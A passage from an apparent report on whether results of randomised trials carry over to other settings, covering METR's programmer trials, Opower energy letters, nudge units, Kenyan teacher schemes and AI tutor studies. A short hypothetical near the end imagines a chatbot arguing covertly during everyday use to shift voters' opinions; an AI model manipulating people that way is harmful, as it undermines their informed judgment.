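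Effects can vary widely even within one firm. The consultants in the trial by Wiles and colleagues had the same employer and used the same model, but their gain on the coding task was almost three times their gain on the prediction task. Only about half of the 986 consultants who began the trial submitted work, which could bias the comparison if people in the two groups left for different reasons.

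### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's result surprised almost everyone, including the participants. The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects typically had over a million lines of code and strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each job, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none. Randomising jobs instead of people lets researchers compare each programmer's work with and without AI.

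The programmers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, each taking about two hours. Becker and colleagues estimate that allowing AI made jobs take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the AI jobs happened to be slightly harder by the programmers' own predictions, and the analysis adjusts for that. The interval is wide and only narrowly excludes zero, so the data suggest a slowdown but leave its size very uncertain.

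The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts, who knew the design, predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers were good at judging which jobs would take longer than others, and their mistake was specifically about AI. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but some of their time went to writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

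This gap is large enough to matter for the choice between local and distant evidence. A manager of these projects who asked the programmers would have expected jobs to take 20% less time. Cui and colleagues' trials would have suggested about the same, because completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending 21% less time on each. Both predictions would have been wrong by about 40 percentage points. In this trial, people's impressions of their own speed were no better a guide than an experiment in another setting, so the value of local evidence depends on how accurately the effect was measured.

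### Why the results differ

Four explanations are plausible: the users' skill, their familiarity with the work, the generation of the tool, and the outcome that researchers measured.

How skill affects the gains from AI varies between settings. The least experienced support agents gained most, as did the less experienced programmers in the three company trials. In Kenya, however, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the draft of the paper, while those with weaker businesses did 8% to 10% worse, so the average effect was close to zero. One possible reason is that the support assistant suggested replies to specific questions, whereas the business owners had to decide which general advice suited them. AI may therefore help beginners most only when it provides something close to the finished answer.

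Familiarity has more consistent support. AI slowed METR's programmers more on tasks they knew better, and many said it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. The consultants, who were working outside their field, gained a lot. With ChatGPT, consultants who had some coding experience matched professional data scientists on two of the three tasks. But neither trial assigned familiarity at random, and Becker and colleagues caution that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including familiarity and project size, unclear evidence for ten, and evidence against six.

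There is evidence that newer tools have larger effects, as expected. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar programmers a year earlier. Tools that complete code as people type raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. This was not a trial, so part of the increase may come from people adopting tools just as they became busier, although the researchers matched programmers on earlier activity and checked for such trends. But tool generation alone can't explain the differences in the table, because METR tested newer tools than Cui and colleagues did and got a worse result.

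The choice of outcome can change a result as much as anything about the users. In the same GitHub data, code-completion tools increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and released versions of software by 10%, so the largest effect was more than 20 times the smallest.

Counting lines of code could even have reversed the finding of METR's trial, the best-known evidence that AI slows programmers down. When AI was allowed, programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had predicted a job would take. Since the jobs took 19% longer, that is roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the jobs before deciding which ones could use AI.

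Some of the apparent spread between AI studies therefore comes from differences in what they measured, not in how much the AI helped. Nobody can yet say what share of the spread this explains, because there are so few studies and they differ in users, tasks and tools at once. The three company trials are a better model for comparing settings, since they tested similar tools on a common outcome.

### One trial with room for variation

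A reanalysis of METR's trial uses the hierarchical model to estimate, from that single result, the average effect across all the settings where someone might have run a similar trial. The 95% interval for the change in completion time runs from about −55% to +193%, or from less than half the time to almost three times as long. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slows people down on average is between 66% and 79%. The estimate for METR's own participants stays close to a 19% increase.

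The width of this interval comes almost entirely from an assumption about how much effects differ between trials, because one trial can't be used to estimate that spread. The −55% to +193% range assumes that the effects of AI on programmers vary about as much as effects do in economics, where the estimate of the spread is based on just six collections of trials with 33 studies in total. With a spread taken from medical trials instead, the range is about −37% to +132%. Both ranges are for the average effect. The prediction interval for the next trial, using the economics spread, is about −71% to +351%.

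The model also assumes that METR's setting is exchangeable with the others, which is doubtful because METR deliberately chose experts working on mature projects. It leaves out the other coding trials and holds AI tools at their early-2025 level. The exact limits therefore deserve little weight. But applying the original interval of 2% to 39% to programmers elsewhere assumes that the spread between settings is zero, which is hard to defend given both Vivalt's and Meager's results.

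More trials would let researchers measure how much effects vary between settings instead of relying on a borrowed estimate, but trials are becoming harder to run. In its late-2025 follow-up, METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI.

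## Who agrees to be studied, and which way does that push the result?

Programmers who refuse to work without AI are probably among those who gain most from it. If they stay out of a trial, it will underestimate the effect for programmers in general, however carefully researchers measure the participants. Firms, schools and other sites also choose whether to join trials. This creates site selection bias if a site's chance of being studied is related to the size of the effect there. Running more trials narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias if the new sites join for the same reasons as the old ones.

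Measuring the bias requires knowing the effect at sites that stayed out of the study, which is normally impossible. The best evidence comes from an American energy programme that began at a few sites and spread to many, with a randomised trial at almost every one.

### The home energy reports

The company Opower sold electricity utilities a two-page letter to send to customers. The letter compared a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses, and gave tips for using less. It was easy to withhold the letter from a random control group, and most households did not know that anyone was studying them. By February 2013, Opower had started 111 trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households, or about one in 12 in the United States.

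Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the average result of the other 101. The conditions for this were unusually good. The ten sites had 508,000 households and were spread around the country, and the letter was almost the same everywhere. Allcott also had data on each household's past electricity use, along with details such as income, house size and type of heating.

In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used two standard methods to adjust this figure for differences between the early and later households, and they predicted savings of about 1.9% and 1.7% at the later sites. The actual average there was 1.26%. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

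The adjustment for electric heating made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved more after getting the letter, and they made up 36% of homes at the later sites, compared with 12% at the first ten. So the adjustment raised the prediction, but the true effect at the later sites was lower. Allcott also predicted the result at each later site separately, and found no correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

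The early sites had larger effects for several reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join early, and their customers responded more to the letters. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked and governments had tightened conservation rules. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they paid less attention to what the utility sent them. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who had the most electricity to save, and added other customers later. On average, each new group of customers at a utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the group before.

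Utilities targeted heavy users, but the early utilities themselves were rarely chosen for how well the letters would work there. Opower's founders began with personal contacts and approached 50 to 100 utilities to get the first ten. Neither they nor the utilities knew where the letters would work best. Starting with willing partners was a sensible way to launch the programme, but it made the early results a poor forecast of later results.

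Even across 111 trials, the participating utilities had richer and more environmentalist customers than the average American utility. Allcott calculated that applying their average result to the whole country would overstate the first year's savings by $350 million. That calculation corrects only for measured differences between utilities, which explained just under a third of the decline in effects from earlier to later sites.

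### Selection in the other direction

A programme can also have a smaller effect at the sites that get studied than at the rest. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* (2016), Bell, Olsen and colleagues listed the American school districts that had taken part in 11 education studies, then used national data on Reading First, a federal reading programme, to work out what a study in those districts would have found. Such a study would have underestimated the programme's effect by 0.10 standard deviations, which they consider a substantial error.

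The districts that join rigorous studies are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average, according to Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Can External Validity Bias Be Reduced*. Researchers may prefer large districts because they need many schools, a reason unrelated to how well a programme works. Something similar seems to have happened in England, where *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* found that districts with more clients were more likely to host employment and welfare pilots. The study rejected the hypothesis that this process directly favoured districts where the effect would be larger, though it defined such districts narrowly.

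Allcott also suggests that effects might be smaller at early partners because an organisation that likes trying new programmes may already run several good ones, which leaves less for the next one to improve.

### When random assignment puts people off

Sites and people may also refuse to take part because of random assignment. In *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, the economist James Heckman (1991) uses the term randomisation bias for the error that results when random assignment changes who takes part, so that participants differ from the people a programme would normally serve.

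Heckman's main example is a trial of job training funded by the American government under the Job Training Partnership Act. More than 90% of the training centres that the organisers approached refused to join. Of 228 centres that gave their concerns, 62% mentioned the ethics or public image of random assignment, and 48% worried that turning away some applicants for the control group would make it harder to recruit enough trainees.

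The organisers increased the centres' compensation sevenfold. At some centres they also reduced the share of applicants turned away from a half to as little as a sixth, which made the comparison less precise. Centres still had to attract extra applicants to fill the control group, and these people differed from the ones they usually served, so the trial altered the programme it was supposed to measure.

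Only 16 centres took part. Heckman and Jeffrey Smith later reported that Congress responded to the estimates from these centres by cutting the programme's funding for young people from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

Medical trials have had similar problems. In one study of sick children, 4% of parents refused to join the part without random assignment. When researchers asked some of the same parents to join a randomised part, 34% refused, although the treatments were no more threatening. In a trial of a treatment for cirrhosis, a liver disease, patients in the control group died at a substantially lower rate than patients who had refused to join, even though both groups received the same care. The people who refused evidently differed from those who agreed.

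Heckman shows that such refusals need not bias the estimated effect if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, or if people cannot tell in advance how much they will gain. An unemployed person may have little idea how much a training course will raise their pay. Programmers who use AI every day have much stronger views about what it does for them, and they may act on those views even if the views are partly wrong.

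Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, considers risky treatments, which have a real chance of making things appreciably worse at a site. Managers who expect harm will refuse to test such a treatment, so trials will take place mostly where managers expect it to work. If their expectations are at all accurate, the average result will overstate the effect at sites in general, and repeating the trial at other willing sites will not correct this.

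Ahlin argues that a simple comparison between sites that adopted the treatment and sites that didn't could be more accurate than a trial at willing sites. Suppose that the effect at willing sites is 10 points above the overall average, but that these sites would have done 8 points worse than the others without the treatment. A trial at willing sites removes only the second difference, so its estimate is 10 points too high. The simple comparison includes both differences, which partly cancel out, so its estimate is only 2 points too high. This depends on luck, since the two errors could equally add together instead, and Ahlin's argument is theoretical. But it does support the narrower conclusion, which is hard to dispute, that a manager who would have refused the trial has good reason to doubt that its result applies to their own site.

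### The size of the error

The same formula covers sites, people and tasks:

bias = covariance of participation and effect ÷ participation rate

Participation is the probability that a site, person or task enters the trial, and the participation rate is its average. The covariance is positive if those with larger effects are more likely to enter, and negative if they are less likely. In *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, Andrews and Oster (2017) derive an equivalent result and credit a closely related one to Olsen and colleagues.

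Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a group's programming tasks and 60% on the other half, and that all the tasks take equally long without it. The true average saving is 35%. Programmers choose which tasks to enter in a trial, knowing that they may have to do them without AI. They enter 90% of the tasks on which AI saves little and only 30% of those on which it saves a lot. The researchers will then find an average saving of

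(0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 22.5%

The formula gives the same answer. The average of participation times effect is (0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 60) ÷ 2 = 13.5, while average participation times average effect is 0.6 × 35 = 21. The covariance is 13.5 − 21 = −7.5, and dividing it by the average participation of 0.6 gives a bias of −12.5 percentage points.

A low participation rate does not by itself bias the estimate. If programmers had entered 30% of both kinds of task, the estimate would have been correct on average. Entering 9% and 3% would have given the same 22.5% as entering 90% and 30%, because only the ratio between the two rates matters.

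The bias can also reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a better model comes out the next year and saves 80% of the time on the second kind of task, so programmers now enter only 10% of those tasks. The true average saving rises from 35% to 45%, but the trial's estimate falls from 22.5% to 17%. Anyone comparing the two trials would conclude that AI had become less useful.

Researchers usually can't calculate the bias, because they don't know the effect on tasks that weren't in the trial. Andrews and Oster suggest estimating the bias from characteristics that researchers can measure. Their example is a Chinese firm that tested working from home on employees who volunteered. The firm knew each person's commute time, but not how good they were at motivating themselves.

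Suppose reweighting for measured characteristics lowers the estimated gain from 20% to 15%. If people volunteer because of how much they will gain, and the measured characteristics explain half of the variation in gains, the full correction is roughly twice as large, which leaves a gain of 10%. If the characteristics explain only a quarter of the variation, the correction is four times as large, which leaves no gain. The method is most accurate when participation is close to random. It would have failed in the energy trials, where one adjustment for measured characteristics moved the prediction in the wrong direction.

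### METR's late-2025 experiment

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result of its first, in which AI slowed experienced programmers. METR (2026) recruited 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. The 47 newcomers worked on a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and less mature ones. As before, METR randomised tasks rather than people. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

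| Group | Change in time per task with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include slowdowns. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, mainly because programmers had become much less willing to work without AI.

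Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even though METR would pay them and let them choose their own tasks. One member of the original group said they were "torn" between helping to update the evidence and using AI. METR thinks the trial therefore missed the people with the highest expectations of AI.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that they guessed would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. If that guess was right, the data left out tasks on which AI would have saved 90% of the time.

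METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers got less in return for giving up AI. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that programmers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and partly because of the lower pay. The trial can't separate the two causes, because both changed between the first trial and the second.

After random assignment, some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This weakens the comparison even for the tasks in the trial, since the unfinished ones may have been the slowest. Some programmers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI.

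The way people used AI made it hard to measure how long a task took. By late 2025, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and they often did something else while the agent worked. If an agent runs for an hour while its user spends 50 minutes on another project, the task could count as an hour of work or as ten minutes. Counting the full hour would hide most of the benefit. METR judged these problems less serious than the refusals and the missing tasks.

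The change from +19% to −18% is therefore weak evidence about how much the tools improved. Only ten of the original 16 programmers came back, and they may have submitted different kinds of tasks the second time. METR still thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this partly on conversations with them.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

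TFD (2026), an outside analyst, looked for signs of this bias in METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated an average speed-up of 6% for all the programmers together. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's explanation, because it suggests that AI helped more on the tasks programmers most wanted to use it for. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after seeing that higher cutoffs gave bigger differences, and did not report how uncertain the estimates were.

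TFD also estimated a separate effect for each programmer, and the largest was a 25% speed-up. It then made a rough correction for selection, assuming that half of the programmers and half of the tasks were missing, that the missing programmers would also have had a 25% speed-up, and that speed-ups would have been 7 percentage points larger on the missing tasks. This amounts to averaging speed-ups of roughly 6%, 13%, 25% and 32%, which TFD put at about 20%.

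TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high figure and did not present it as a best guess. The missing programmers are unlikely to all match the best of 57. The share of missing tasks may also be too high, because programmers who withheld some tasks presumably submitted others, and METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of people and tasks. But nobody measured the effect on the missing work, and a few tasks that took two hours instead of 20 would raise the average a lot. The data are not enough to determine which error is larger.

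Surveys can include people who would refuse a trial, but they can overstate the gains from AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI had increased the value of their work. The typical estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR has tentative reasons to think these figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that programmers had overestimated their gains before. The highest estimates also looked exaggerated when METR examined some respondents' public work.

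### Which direction to expect

Enthusiasm for the treatment made the early energy results too high and probably made METR's later results too low. Utilities had to join Opower's programme to get its letters, so the keenest joined first. Programmers already had AI and had to give it up for half of their tasks to join METR's trial, so the keenest users had the most reason to decline.

This suggests a rough rule that if people can get the tool only by taking part in an AI trial, those who expect to benefit will join and the result will tend to be too high. If the tool is already available, they will tend to stay away and the result will be too low. The rule works only if people's expectations are related to their actual gains, and programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged theirs.

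When an AI company picks a partner firm to test a new product, the trial is more likely to overestimate the product's effect than to underestimate it. The company has a commercial interest in a good result, and it will find it easiest to work with firms that have keen managers, well-organised data and staff who want to try the tool. Ahlin's argument also applies, since a manager who thinks that AI will disrupt the work can refuse. But the trial could underestimate the effect if the partner already has such good tools and experienced staff that AI has little to add. Knowing how many firms refused, and why, would help readers judge which error is more likely.

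The expected direction of the selection bias may change after the product is released. A firm that depends on an AI tool will not want to take it away from half its staff for several months, while a firm that hardly uses it won't mind. Later trials could then find smaller effects than earlier ones even if the tool had improved, as in the invented example.

When volunteers stand in for attackers, the direction of the error is unclear, because real attackers do not enrol and their determination and skill could make the uplift larger or smaller. People who rely heavily on AI may also avoid a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, in case they have to work without it. If so, the measured uplift would be too low even for ordinary novices. An underestimate might lead a firm to pass up a tool that would save it money, but a government could take the same underestimate as evidence that a dangerous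 model was safe.

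## Does the effect survive when use spreads beyond the trial?

Correcting for who joined a trial shows what other people would have gained from the same treatment. But the treatment often changes as it spreads. Busier staff deliver it, less interested people receive it, and the researchers who answered questions during the pilot move on. Economists call the resulting decline in the effect a voltage drop.

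The effect often seems to decline partly because the pilot overestimated it. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The error in any one pilot is zero on average, but governments adopt the programme with the best result. If ten teams test programmes that each truly add 5 points, and every estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the best result will average nearly 13 points. With two teams it would average about 8, so the overestimate grows as more teams compete.

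Other losses are real decreases in the effect, which can occur when later users have less to gain than trial participants. Researchers with a fixed budget have a reason to recruit people who expect to benefit, since those people will take part for less money. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite trials in which fortified salt reduced anaemia among adolescent women, and a later study of a broader population that found no effect.

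A treatment can also be poorly delivered outside the trial. This happened twice after the class-size experiment in Tennessee, one of the three studies available to the Californian official in Imbens's example. Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to shrink their classes, but the average class only went from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not improve. California did make classes smaller across the state, but it hired many inexperienced teachers without full certification to staff them, and the gains were significantly smaller than in the experiment.

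Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend using technology wherever possible to keep a programme faithful to its original design. AI has an advantage here because the thousandth school can get exactly the same model as the first, but people may use it differently. In *Will It Scale?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Al-Ubaydli and List describe a smart thermostat that was expected to save a lot of energy. The savings did not appear when thousands of households installed it, because most undid the energy-saving settings.

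### A method that needed several designs

The Indian charity Pratham spent more than a decade learning how to make one teaching method work in government schools. The method groups children by what they can already do instead of by age, and teaches basic reading and arithmetic from that level. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes the randomised trials that guided the work. The method raised test scores when assistants hired by the charity taught it in two cities, and again when village volunteers taught it outside school.

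Pratham then trained government teachers and gave them the materials, but scores did not improve during the school year. Government teachers were evidently able to use the method, since those in the state of Bihar got good results with it at summer camps. During term, though, teachers were expected to finish the official textbook, and they went back to teaching from it.

Pratham responded with two new designs. In Haryana, schools set aside an hour for the method, regrouped the children for that hour, and had government supervisors check on the teachers. Hindi scores rose by about 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, where the school system was weaker, Pratham's own staff ran short, intensive camps inside the schools, and the gains were several times larger. The original pilots measured the method's effect correctly but could not have shown that it needed its own hour, because the assistants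 and volunteers, unlike regular teachers, had no textbook to finish.

### The same contract under two managers

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested directly whether it matters who runs a programme. They randomly split 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group got an extra teacher through a scheme run by the charity World Vision, each school in the second got one through a government-run scheme, and schools in the third got no extra teacher. Both schemes used the same fixed-term contracts, which schools could end if dissatisfied.

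After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in the control schools. In the government's schools the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

The contrast is less certain than those two figures suggest. Both are adjusted for the schools' scores before the trial, which happened to be higher in the government's group. Without that adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12. Bold and colleagues checked the random assignment and the tests for faults and found nothing worrying, so adjusting is reasonable. Even with the adjustment, the 95% interval for the gap between the two schemes runs from about −0.02 to 0.35, which includes zero, although the interval from an alternative analysis narrowly excludes it.

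Differences in the teachers' age, education and training explained little of the gap. Late pay may have contributed, since teachers waited an average of three months for their salaries under the government and two under the charity. Politics probably mattered more, because a short contract gives teachers little reason to work hard if they expect a permanent job anyway. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but 38% of those in the government's scheme felt that the union represented them, compared with 15% in the charity's.

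In schools where the teacher had no contact with the union or with the 18,000, the gap was about half as large. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned union contact at random. But if the explanation is right, no ordinary pilot could have revealed the problem, since a union is unlikely to call a national strike over 64 teachers.

Bold and colleagues also varied the scheme's design. Government schools gained about 0.5 standard deviations when teachers were paid more and hired centrally, and the school's management committee was trained to supervise them. Only four schools tried that combination, so the figure is very rough. The national programme left out the training, so it most resembled a version that had done badly in the trial.

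### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves the options and financial incentives almost unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) compared 26 published academic trials of nudges with 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The units shared all their results, including unpublished ones.

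| | Academic trials | Nudge units' trials |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people per treatment | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share acting without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | +8.7 points | +1.4 points |

The effect in government programmes was smaller than the published one, though many people had expected something like the published effect. The median forecast for the units' trials was 4 points, while people who worked on nudges professionally forecast just under 2, which was much closer to the actual result.

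Most of the gap comes from selective publication of academic trials. A typical academic trial was too small to reliably detect an effect below about 6 points, so a true effect of 2 points would be statistically significant only if chance had inflated the estimate. Results just above the significance threshold were more than four times as common as results just below it. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academics were about a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial with no significant result as one with a significant result.

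In the published version (2022), selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between the two averages, and differences in the kinds of nudge explain most of the rest. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choice itself, whereas the units mostly sent letters and emails. Without selective publication, which accounts for about 5 points of the 7.3-point gap, the academic average would have been around 3.6 points, still more than twice the government figure. The two sets of trials tested different nudges, so this comparison does not show how much less effective any particular nudge becomes when a government adopts it.

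The same problem could affect AI trials, which are often small. The median trial in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants in total, less than a quarter as many as a single group in the typical academic nudge trial. The direction of the bias is harder to guess for AI, because a finding that AI slows people down can attract as much attention as one that it helps a lot. Selective publication would then exaggerate effects in both directions and make settings look more different than they are.

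### Offering a tool and using it

Most organisations can only offer people an AI tool, and some of those people will not use it. If non-users are unaffected, then

effect of the offer = take-up × effect on users

In a hypothetical pilot, 80% of staff use an AI assistant, and their output rises by 25%. Offering the assistant therefore raises average output by 0.8 × 25% = 20%. The firm then gives the assistant to everyone, without the pilot's training sessions, and only 30% of staff use it.

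| Situation | Take-up | Effect on users | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Wide use, same gain for users | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Wide use, smaller gain without training | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| Wide use, only those who gain most use it | 30% | 40% | 12% |

Lower take-up alone removes more than half of the benefit. The average effect on users can also change, and may rise if the people who stop using the assistant are those who gained least from it. A firm that knows only how many staff use the assistant can't tell which of the last three rows describes its situation.

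The formula needs another term if the tool affects non-users. If each of the 70% who don't use the assistant loses 2% of their output to checking their colleagues' AI-written work, the second row becomes 7.5% − 0.7 × 2% = 6.1%.

A trial report may give the effect of the offer, the effect on users, or both. A school district deciding whether to buy a tutor needs the effect of the offer at the take-up its own schools would have. The effect on users is more relevant to a student who already intends to use the tutor. Three 2026 trials of AI tutors show how much the choice of effect matters and how easily the condition about non-users fails.

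### Three AI tutors

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini as a tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each topic and led a discussion afterwards. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

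Take-up was unusually high, with 69% of students completing the requested 12 hours. The offer had an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, and the report divides this by 0.69 to estimate the effect of completing the 12 hours at 0.38. That calculation assumes that students who did less than 12 hours gained nothing, which is implausible for someone who did 11. The report also estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour of use, which implies a gain of about 0.19 for 12 hours, half the other estimate. The 0.26 figure is safer to use because it doesn't assume that students who did less than 12 hours gained nothing, or that every hour adds the same gain.

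That effect might still shrink in a national programme. Every school would need devices and trained teachers, and students who started further behind gained less. A student who started one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06, if the trend in the data is linear. Google and Fab AI were surprised by how high take-up was, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%.

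American schools have had more trouble getting students to use such tools. According to LA School Report, a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme found that students used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Struggling students in randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website of mathematics exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Those in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software. Being assigned to Khan Academy raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

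96% of students tried the tutor, but few relied on it. The median student sent it a message on 33% of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Take-up was therefore 96%, 33% or 17%, depending on what counts as use. Dividing the second-year gain of 0.08 by those rates would give an effect on users of 0.08, 0.24 or 0.47.

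None of the three would be the effect of the AI. Students who ignored the tutor still did the exercises, so non-users were affected too. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without any AI, and Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the tutor need not have contributed to their results. They also report an effect of 0.14 for students who stayed in the remedial programme all year. Khan, who founded Khan Academy, says in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this is the number to anchor on. The figure is useful for a student who will stay all year, but a district that budgeted on it would expect about twice the benefit it was likely to get.

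Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades in a trial at a large American university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 students, and randomly gave some of the instructors a tutor that drew on their own course materials. Among sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though that estimate is less certain.

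The most likely explanation is that the tutor replaced other studying. Participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and about 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, compared with 11% for practice. If that is right, persuading more students to use the tutor would have lowered grades further. However, there were only 30 instructors, and grades depend partly on how strictly each one marks.

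These trials differ in the students' age, the tutor and the test, so nobody can attribute the contrast in results to any one difference. The results are consistent with AI helping when a teacher builds lessons around it, adding little when students can ignore it, and doing harm when it replaces practice. Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in November 2026, up from 20 in March, but still warns against generalising from them across American schools.

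### Persuasion in ordinary use

Low take-up can also make a danger smaller than a trial suggests. In a hypothetical trial, researchers arrange for every participant to talk with a chatbot that argues openly against their view of an economic policy, so take-up is 100%. Average opinion moves by 20 percentage points.

Outside the trial, people could decline the conversation. If one voter in 20 agreed to it and the others were unaffected, average opinion would move by 5% × 20 points, or 1 point. That could still matter in a close vote, but applying the 20-point result to a whole electorate would overestimate the shift twentyfold. A chatbot that argued covertly during everyday use would not need anyone's agreement, but it could argue only when the policy came up and would have to be subtle enough to go unnoticed. The trial of open conversations would therefore be a poor guide to its effect.

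### When a pilot shows too little

Wide use can also increase an effect, because organisations learn. In Tennessee, the gains were concentrated in the second year, when students still in the remedial programme practised for more than 45 minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the extra practice to better delivery as the programme matured. A trial that ended after one year would have understated what the schools could achieve.

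Developers also learn from wide use. Khan Academy found that students weren't seeking out Khanmigo, so in 2026 it redesigned the website to start the tutor automatically during practice. The redesign reached schools after the trial, so whether it will raise scores is unknown. Costs can also fall, as Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe for an American programme for improving behaviour in schools, which became cheaper per school as states built up their own trainers.

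In the invented firm, managers might spend three years working out which jobs suit the assistant and teaching staff to use it for those. If take-up reached 70% and users gained 30%, the average gain across all staff offered it would be 21%, slightly more than in the pilot. Someone who checked after six months would have found a gain of 4.5% and might have cancelled the contract.

Pratham's method recovered in government schools because the charity kept testing and changing how schools used it. An organisation that only buys licences has no reason to expect the same recovery. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) argues that learning software often disappoints at scale because schools have to solve technical problems and rearrange lessons while still unsure that it works. Their experiment in 83 Indian government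 schools tested whether more in-school support would help, and the gains were large, as the title indicates.

A pilot is more likely to overstate the effect of wide use if it came with support that the organisation will later withdraw, and more likely to understate it if the pilot was short and staff had to fit the AI into routines designed for working without it. In many AI trials, researchers are on hand to help and participants have only a few weeks to learn, and the average results do not show which matters more. If the effect rose during the trial, that would be some evidence that people were still learning when it stopped.

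## Do faster tasks add up to more output?

Even when an effect holds up in wide use, it is usually an effect on how long particular tasks take. Firms and governments want to know how much more they will produce. To estimate that from task times, a forecaster has to know what share of all work those tasks make up and whether the rest of the work can keep pace.

### Share times saving

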